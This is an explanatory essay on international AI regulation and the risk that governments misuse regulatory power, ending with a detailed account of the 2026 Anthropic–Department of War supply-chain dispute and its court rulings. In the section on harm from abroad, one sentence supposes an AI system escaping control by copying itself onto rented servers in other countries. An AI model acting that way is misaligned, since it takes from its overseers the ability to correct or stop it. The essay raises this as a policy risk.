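# International AI regulation and the risk of misuse by governments

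## What international AI regulation is, and where it stands

International AI regulation means binding rules on artificial intelligence that states agree on together, with or without a shared body to monitor compliance. Very little of it exists. Governments have so far produced mostly declarations, voluntary pledges and talks, and most of the debate is about proposed rules. The proposals focus on frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A few companies in a few countries build these models, and an accident or attack involving one could do damage far from the country that had the power to prevent it.

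Governments would have to write and enforce such rules, but they also use AI to watch, censor and coerce people. China does so on a large scale, and few rules for frontier models would have much effect without its participation. People who agree about the dangers of AI disagree sharply about whether these uses are a reason to avoid international regulation.

### From shared principles to inspectors

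People also use "international AI regulation" to describe arrangements much weaker than binding rules. The weakest are shared principles, where governments declare what AI ought to be like and nobody checks what they do afterward. In 2021 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, issued a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first widely adopted global standard on AI ethics. UNESCO later added a method for governments to assess their own readiness to develop AI responsibly. A government that ignores either may be embarrassed, but it breaks no law.

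Bodies such as the International Electrotechnical Commission publish technical standards, which set out exactly how to do a particular task, such as testing a system or recording a failure. Companies follow them voluntarily until a national law or a large customer's contract makes them compulsory. Standards can then spread quickly, because a company that sells in many countries would rather use one procedure than several.

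A treaty binds the states that ratify it. Each state usually promises to pass certain domestic laws, and if it fails to, the others have grounds for a legal complaint. They can do little about a failure they can't detect, which is why much of the technical literature is about verification, the methods one party uses to check that another is keeping an agreement. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a fairly general treaty. Some campaigners have drafted far stricter ones that would stop the development of superintelligence.

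The most demanding arrangement adds an agency with inspectors. Advocates usually have in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. A similar agency for AI would probably begin with compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) that companies use to train and run AI models, because a large data centre is harder to hide than software.

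*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models by function. The functions are building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating national policies, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, running joint research, and distributing the technology's benefits and access to it. Only enforcement, and coordination that produces binding commitments, is regulation in the strict sense, so governments can set up a new international AI body without accepting any rules.

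States can also shape AI abroad without creating a new institution. A government can regulate its own market, and foreign companies may then adopt its rules everywhere for convenience. This is known as the "Brussels Effect", after the European Union's success with it. A government can also restrict exports of the chips that AI needs, or argue that existing law, such as human rights law or the law of war, already applies. According to *International AI Institutions*, trends in world politics generally favour these approaches, because states have tended to extend old institutions before founding new ones, and the United States has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements. Creating an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency would go against these trends.

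### Why the work falls to national authorities

Because treaties bind states rather than the companies that train frontier models, almost every proposal relies on a national regulator to carry out treaty duties domestically and to license, test or block AI systems.

Suppose fifty states agree that no company may release a frontier model until someone outside the company has tested whether it helps people make biological weapons. Each state passes a statute that names a regulator and allows it to demand documents, run the tests and block releases. Companies send their files to the regulator in their own country, which reports to the other parties. That country's police and courts deal with any company that cheats, but if the regulator cheats, by passing a favoured company or inventing a fault in another, the other forty-nine states may learn of it late or never.

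Even an international agency with inspectors still depends on national governments. National authorities keep accounts of their nuclear material and submit them to the IAEA, whose inspectors compare the accounts with what they find on site. The European Union is a partial exception, because the European Commission itself supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, but national authorities enforce much of the rest of the EU's AI Act. There is no comparable supranational body outside Europe.

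A stricter treaty therefore tends to mean a stronger national regulator. The regulator will know more than anyone else outside the AI companies about what their models can do, and it can decide which models reach the public. These powers make the rules work, but they also worry people who distrust the government in question.

### Two kinds of government misuse

Government misuse here means a government's use of AI, or of its powers over AI companies, to repress, spy on or punish people outside proper legal limits. These two kinds of misuse need to be treated separately.

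One problem is the use of AI against people. For example, a security service might match faces from street cameras against a list of protesters, a censor's office might have a model read every post on a social network and delete the critical ones, or a ministry might score citizens for loyalty and withhold passports from those who score badly. According to Hickok and colleagues, the UN's human rights office addressed this problem in a 2021 report on privacy. The report recommended a ban on AI applications that cannot operate in line with human rights law and a moratorium on the sale and use of high-risk ones.

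The second kind of misuse is using power over AI companies for political ends. A government can do this even if it has no AI system of its own. It may control a licence a company needs or a contract the company depends on, and it can let the company know what it wants, such as more favourable chatbot answers about the president, a journalist's chat logs, or a delay for a rival whose owner gave money to the opposition. Much of this can happen by phone, and outsiders will find it hard to distinguish from ordinary supervision.

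Police forces can already buy face recognition without any AI regulator existing, so a treaty on frontier models would hardly add to their ability to do so, and one with the right clauses might even restrain them. A licensing system, however, would give officials a new way to put pressure on companies, because they could threaten to withhold a licence. A government that can block a company's next model is also in a good position to ask that company for help with surveillance.

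If a government abuses AI at home, the case for international rules could weaken, because the rules would give more power to a government that has already misused it, or strengthen, because domestic law has failed and outside commitments are one of the few checks left. The case could also strengthen because the dangers that cross borders remain as large as before. Or the abuse may not affect whether there should be rules, but change what they should say about who holds the files, who can appeal, and which powers the regulator should never receive. The answer may also depend on whose government it is. Someone in a democracy may fear their own government's regulator, or may fear that an authoritarian rival will sign the treaty and ignore it, and a remedy for one of these fears may do nothing for the other.

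### The United Nations, Paris and Manchester

As of early December 2026, no treaty limits how capable a frontier model may become or requires a company to stop training one. The UN has done the most to build institutions. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by an advisory body under Secretary-General António Guterres, turned attention from principles to the design of institutions, and two bodies followed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, researchers and civil society. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

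The panel released a preliminary report at that meeting. Hickok and colleagues write that it presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions, so the UN's work partly overlaps with the problem of government misuse. Their account is favorable, and they write for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that had proposed an international panel to the UN. In Geneva, Guterres announced measures that were modest compared with the warnings: a child safety pledge, a network and a fund to help countries build AI capacity, and an initiative on environmental transparency.

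The panel's obvious forerunner is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reports on the science and leaves policy to governments. *International AI Institutions* lists several reasons to expect less from an AI version. The IPCC followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments, scientists agree much less about some AI risks than about warming, and researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get the data. Lack of data seems the most serious problem for frontier models, because the companies hold most of the evidence.

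On 23 November Guterres went further and called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will be in office when the deadline arrives. The UN process closest to producing binding law covers only autonomous weapons. A group of government experts is discussing a legal instrument to prohibit those that cannot comply with the law of war.

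Smaller groups have tried to move faster. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026), the signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Nearly every company that builds frontier models falls under US or Chinese jurisdiction, so even where a company did sign, no regulator in its home country has a duty to hold it to its promise.

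On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He intends to seek agreement on it in 2027, when Britain will preside over the G20 group of large economies (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill. Britain would then be asking other countries for commitments before it had an AI statute of its own to back them.

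### The US–China dialogue of 2026

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to any agreement, held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. On 24 September, during the visit, Donald Trump played down any prospect of new rules, saying that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

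The two governments still reached an agreement the next day. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official versions, each about three sentences long. The versions nearly match, but the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, where the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House had announced that both sides would use Trump's term.

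Neither wording defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at once that nobody knew which events would justify using the channel or what one side would then tell the other. More than seven weeks later, EconoTimes found in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, expected competition to keep cooperation shallow. Kreps told ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also prize AI as a way to get ahead.

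*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Six days later the United States tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Trump also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI: "Frankly, I won't allow that." Xi, by contrast, called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

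The most definite result came the next day, when Bessent described the agreement in a television interview, covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said both that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". Only the first version would clearly cover a single drone's choice of target. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

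Neither the September wording nor Bessent's account of November covers how either government uses AI on its own people. That omission may have made agreement easier, because a country can benefit from a warning about a runaway model or an autonomous weapon regardless of what it thinks of the sender's police and courts. A licensing treaty would require much more trust, because each side would have to rely on the other's regulator to test models honestly and stop the dangerous ones.

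## The case for international rules

The case for international rules starts from the fact that a country can write careful rules for frontier models, enforce them honestly, and still be harmed by a model trained abroad. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found several reasons to prefer agreements between states to domestic regulation. Harm from AI crosses borders, and competition between states could lead them to neglect safety. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably take cooperation too. Other advocates add that developers can move to wherever the rules are weakest.

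### Harm from abroad

Suppose a company in a country with no AI regulator trains a model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Thieves then copy the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it. A neighboring country may require its own companies to test for this ability, but those tests would not keep the virus out. Loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, poses the same problem, because a system could copy itself onto rented servers in any country that offers them.

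Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, writes that efforts to contain behaviour with global reach are "only as strong as their weakest link". The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose contributors come mostly from Chinese companies and institutes, makes the same point about single-country rules and calls for a framework centred on the United Nations. Its figures are less persuasive than its reasoning, because the 11,079 cyber incidents it cites for the year to June 2024, 322 of which affected several EU countries at once, include attacks of every kind, with or without AI. The case for international rules rests mainly on very large harms that have not happened yet.

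Existing international law offers little protection against them. According to Chesterman, a state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not damage other states, and it must warn them if something goes wrong. A state that took such care is not responsible for an accident or for the malicious acts of a rogue group. States accepted a stricter duty for space objects in 1972, agreeing that the launching state must pay for any damage on the ground, whoever was at fault. No equivalent exists for AI, and compensation would be of little use after a catastrophe. Warnings can also come late. The Soviet government was slow to raise the alarm over the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, and only then did states agree on a duty to report such accidents.

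### Developers can move

If one country tightens its rules on AI, some development may move elsewhere. Chesterman gives the example of the 2001 American restrictions on stem cell research, which drove the research to other countries. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, warns of a "compute haven", a country whose weak rules attract AI developers as a tax haven attracts money.

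Frontier AI development is harder to relocate than a biology laboratory. Belfield estimated that by 2030 a single training run could need tens of millions of top chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. A company could not quickly move that infrastructure to another country, but it could build its next data centre in a country with looser rules, and a government with cheap energy and little regulation could compete to host it.

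The same dependence on hardware gives other states a way to stop a haven from forming. Many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on just one to three companies. By comparison, the nuclear goods already under export controls have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. A few governments acting together could therefore refuse to supply a haven, and an agreement might work before every country had joined. Belfield concedes that the argument would be much weaker if developers learned to train frontier models on scattered computers or with far less compute.

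### The cost of regulating alone

When a government holds its companies back, its country immediately loses business and perhaps military strength, while companies abroad carry on. Chesterman's later essay in Just Security, *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, describes most states as more afraid of regulating AI too much than too little. At the time, no major jurisdiction had banned work towards general AI, either because the threat did not seem immediate or because a ban might push the research elsewhere. Governments can therefore face race dynamics, the pressure to cut safety because a rival may get ahead, even if they would all prefer to go slower.

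In a simple example, two states each decide whether to hold their AI companies back until models pass safety tests or let them race. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means a better result for that state.

| What the two states do | Ordinary race | Dangerous race |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 1.5 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2.5 for the racer, 1 for the other |

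In the ordinary race, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing brings it 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. So both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. More trust would not solve it, because a state certain of the other's restraint would still gain by racing.

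If both governments come to believe that hurried development could cause a disaster that also harms the state that races, the payoff from racing alone falls to 2.5, below the 3 from mutual restraint. If each state expects the other to hold back, neither has a reason to race. But a state that expects the other to race still does better by racing, with 1.5 instead of 1. In this situation, called an assurance problem, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects of the other.

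The payoffs also determine how sure a state must be that the other side will hold back before it does the same. If the chance of that is *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*). Holding back is the better choice when *p* is above one half. If the disaster would cross borders and hurt the state that held back, lowering its payoff from 1 to 0.5, *p* has to be above two thirds. Cross-border harm gives states more reason to want an agreement, but they must also trust each other more before they can rely on one.

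The two governments can escape the ordinary race only if both believe in the danger. If only one does, the other will race regardless, and the worried government will race too, because racing then gives it a payoff of 1.5 instead of 1. This is a good reason for shared scientific assessments, even non-binding ones.

The most pessimistic supporters of international rules expect superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to kill everyone no matter who builds it. In their view, a country loses nothing by holding back, because winning the race would bring it no benefit. They think the main obstacle is that governments do not believe in the danger. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt led by the United States and China but admit that the political will for it does not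 yet exist.

### Penalties or reassurance

The two versions of the race call for different institutions. In the ordinary race, the expected penalty for cheating has to exceed the 1 point it gains. If inspectors would catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than 2 points. Such an agreement needs both an agency that can find violations and members willing to impose serious penalties, such as trade sanctions or a cut-off from new chips. When states face the same choice every year, the threat of a return to racing may be a large enough penalty, unless one side can use a single year in front to build a lead that the other can never close.

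When two states both fear that an AI race will end in disaster, each wants to hold back if it can see the other doing so. Inspectors, lists of data centres and a direct line between governments can provide most of the reassurance they need, and penalties can be milder. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed in September is a small step of this sort. It might calm two governments that share this fear, but it would not stop one that expected to win.

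Even governments that trust each other could still need the power to stop their own companies. A company that finishes first keeps the profits but, as Belfield notes, does not have to bear the wider damage to everyone else if something goes wrong. A milder treaty might reduce what states do to one another, but it would probably leave national regulators about as strong as a harsher treaty would.

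### Four proposals

Chesterman's proposal is the most modest of the four. It would create an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA, which has only about 2,500 staff. As with the IAEA, states would share the benefits of the technology and promise not to turn it into a weapon. Governments would agree to ban weapons that lack meaningful human control, systems that nobody could control or contain, and AI that nobody can trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. The agency would also develop safety standards, gather information about rogue systems and help coordinate responses to emergencies. Chesterman thinks comprehensive global regulation is unrealistic and probably undesirable, and would leave enforcement mainly to states.

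Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require audits of any model trained with more than a threshold amount of compute. States would have to pause a model's development if government testers were not convinced that the risk was acceptable. The AI safety institutes that several countries have already founded would do the testing. The treaty would need both the United States and China as members, and would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones. The paper does not specify the compute threshold. The earlier proposals it reviews set theirs anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations (the basic arithmetic steps in training), a ten-thousandfold range.

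Belfield links four institutions. National regulators would supervise frontier training, and an international agency would write common standards and check that countries apply them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country without an approved system of regulation. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly ties trade in nuclear material to IAEA safeguards. The fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together. The plan suits the ordinary race because countries must take part to get the chips. Belfield expects it to take years or decades to build.

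The strictest draft treaty is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations. By Belfield's figures, that is a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so the limit is far below the current frontier. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay from an organisation with its own draft treaty, gives a reason for such a low limit. It argues that the law should stop AI development well before superintelligence, because nobody knows which further advance would produce it. The *Tentative Draft* describes its numbers as guesses and says that its writers are not well versed in international law.

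A new International Superintelligence Agency would run the system. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council would have a seat on its 15-member council, but no veto. The penalties are meant for a state that still thinks it can win the race to build superintelligence. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb data centres in any country that was trying to build it, including one that had never signed. A country that wanted to leave would first have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

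### What national authorities could do

All four proposals would give national authorities new work, though Chesterman's would add the fewest specific powers. Chesterman expects licensing bodies, police forces and national security agencies to regulate AI under domestic law, and would require states to prevent the use of untraceable systems. The proposal does not include a national register of AI systems, which Chesterman considers unworkable on a large scale.

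The other three would give officials a say over which models companies may build.

- **Belfield's regulator** would begin by requiring notice of a frontier training run. Later it could demand a risk assessment, then approve or refuse the run, and finally decide whether the company may release the model.
- **The conditional treaty** would let government testers examine a model's inner workings at intervals during development, and would oblige the state to enforce a pause.
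- **The *If Anyone Builds It* draft** would oblige each state to stop runs above the limit. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the state would have to send the training code to the international agency in advance. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead, although the agency could give itself more time.

A power to pause leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever holds it. Scholefield and colleagues report that AI model testing is still immature. Rewording a question slightly can change the result, and Britain's testing institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A regulator will often have to decide on evidence that reasonable people read differently, which makes favouritism easier to hide.

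Authorities would also learn where the chips are. Belfield would start with a registry based on reports from six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Chips made later could reveal their location, or stop working unless someone kept renewing their permission to run. The registry would cover only the most advanced AI chips, which are fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. The conditional treaty would reach further into ordinary business by requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, much as banks do, and report how much compute they use. Officials could also search customs records, financial data and electricity consumption for signs of undeclared data centres.

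The If Anyone Builds It draft would cover far more owners. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s would have to be kept in a building known to the international agency. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a university department could easily own that many. Each government would have 120 days to find these groups of chips and move them to such buildings. It would then update its list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved an AI chip.

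Inspectors would check the declarations. Belfield suggests they look at randomly chosen chips or racks, partly to protect trade secrets. He treats on-site inspection by an international agency as a distant goal. Scholefield and colleagues would allow routine visits and inspections prompted by suspicion, and think an international body might be best placed to do them because states would distrust it less. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, the agency would monitor declared sites continuously. It could also demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country, if a majority of its council agreed. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

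Only the If Anyone Builds It draft would extend controls to research. A limit on compute becomes useless if someone finds a way to train the same model with much less of it, so the draft restricts work on better training methods and more efficient AI chips. If the agency banned a line of research outright, nobody could fund, teach or publish it. Each country would need a domestic agency to keep in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish those who broke the rules. The international agency could monitor the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who had worked on restricted topics, and governments would have to help. A government that wanted to intimidate these scientists could also use a list of where they work and travel.

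### What the proposals say about abuse

Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone will probably accept some risk of a bad regulator to prevent that. This may be one reason why the stricter proposals contain so little about governments that use their regulatory powers against their own people.

Scholefield and colleagues discuss misuse by people who use models to produce fake content, attack computers or make weapons, but not misuse by governments. They worry about the conflict of interest a company has when it tests its own product. A safety institute that answers to a minister can also have a conflict of interest, but their proposed treaty has no provision for one.

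The If Anyone Builds It draft deals mostly with abuse by one state against another. No member may use an attack on a data centre as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a regime, and the attacker must publish its reasons and submit to a review by the council. Monitoring of chips should not expose military secrets or users' private data. People who report breaches of the treaty or activities that threaten human extinction would get strong protection, including asylum, and any contract meant to silence them would be void. This protection would not clearly cover an official who revealed that the domestic agency was harassing a government's critics. Researchers could ask where the limits of permitted work lie, and penalties would have to be proportionate, but the draft provides no appeal for researchers punished unfairly.

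Belfield discusses misuse by governments mainly when considering who should build the most advanced AI. The paper ranks three kinds of project by how well they would avoid misuse, including misuse that erodes democracy from within. A joint project of allied states comes first, private companies second and a single national project last. Belfield argues that a leader would find it harder to do something reckless in secret if several governments and companies had to go along with it. But Belfield also expects the United States to make the final decisions, with allies consulted or merely informed, so this check would depend heavily on the allies' willingness to leave. The paper therefore also calls for oversight by Congress and the courts. Belfield says much less about abuse of the power to approve training runs, but suggests usage reports that show whether a chip is busy without revealing what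 it is computing.

Chesterman comes closest to addressing how an ordinary regulator can go wrong. The paper warns of capture, in which officials come to share the aims of the industry they supervise, and notes that broad or vague laws give agencies wide discretion. Chesterman proposes an AI ombudsperson in each country, independent of government and industry, who could open inquiries without a complaint, see documents that would otherwise stay privileged, and publish the results. The ombudsperson's recommendations would not have to be binding, so a government could reject them as long as it gave its reasons.

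## The case that governments will abuse power over AI

Some people accept that frontier models are dangerous but still do not want officials to have the power to license or block them. A legislature may create that power for good reasons, but it cannot choose who will hold it ten years later. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this case in March 2026 in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. His main evidence was a then-new dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. No AI regulator took part. The officials used, or threatened to use, laws that Congress had passed for other purposes.

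### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War used a special version, Claude Gov, under looser terms than the public gets. The terms came to allow uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic, lists as undisputed that these two limits existed only in the written terms. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or switch off a model once the department had installed it.

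The department did not treat the limits as a security problem at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn they discussed putting Claude on another of the department's platforms, and the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two limits.

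Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the winter exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote the existing rules. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

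Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as indispensable.

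### From ultimatum to blacklist

Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, allowing six months for agencies that depended on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on social media. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this ban.

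The paperwork came afterwards. Michael completed a four-page risk memorandum on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. The department's own regulations required the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its official notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here."

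The "supply-chain risk" label normally goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). Other agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the agency that oversees housing finance, quickly followed the president's instruction. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the designation meant for them. The company told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if they took full effect.

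The government soon stopped acting as though it feared sabotage. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it planned to use for defensive cybersecurity, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Department of War, was already deploying the model.

### The Pentagon's reasons

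The department's best reason, which applies to any supplier, is that a military that builds its operations around a product does not want the seller deciding which lawful operations the product may support. After Lin's ruling, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the department, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for commanders. Patel largely agrees. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's satellite internet if Musk judged that a war lacked congressional approval. Patel says that in Hegseth's place he would probably have rejected Anthropic's terms too.

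Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, made the same point on democratic grounds. He argued that even a simple rule against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting, and that elected leaders should make those decisions. Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, grants that this could be a reason to end the contract, but he thinks democracy does not require a private company to supply whatever the government wants on the government's terms. He also cites a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies' limits on military use as to oppose them.

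The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the limits on these uses would have restricted the department little in practice, though they would still have given Anthropic a say in what "mass surveillance" means.

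Michael also complained about Anthropic in particular. He said that at a meeting in December 2025 its leaders had suggested that the department call the company for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic had meant this as a concession, but an officer in the middle of an operation might well see it as a veto. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports linked this to the January raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

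The government's account of the danger changed in court. On 17 March Michael said that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, when the court had evidence that Anthropic had no access to installed models, he wrote only about the risk from future versions. At the May hearing the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

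The worry about future versions is serious. The department would need new models every few months, and its testers could miss a hidden change in behaviour. But the same risk exists with every company that sells AI to the military, as Lin noted. Anthropic differed mainly in having openly refused some uses, and a company that planned to tamper with its models in secret would have had little reason to start a public argument. None of the department's reasons explains why a contractor could not use Claude for work unrelated to the military, or why the department could not simply have stopped buying it.

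### Two courts and two definitions

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws. Both laws let the department exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk", but they define the term differently.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
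| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Result | Designation set aside, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, and ruled permanently against most of them in August. She held that Section 3252 is about covert acts, such as hidden code, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by insisting on a contract term. She also found that Hegseth had not shown that he had considered less drastic measures, as the law required, and that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, without first giving it a chance to respond. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

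The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote its September decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined.

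The majority read "manipulate" to cover the way Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in training. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also decided that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of Anthropic's views on AI safety. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum, which lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that had raised the risk.

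Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it meant deliberate and deceptive subversion. As Bot Mutiny reports, she warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include government contractors, called the ruling "troubling" for a similar reason in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

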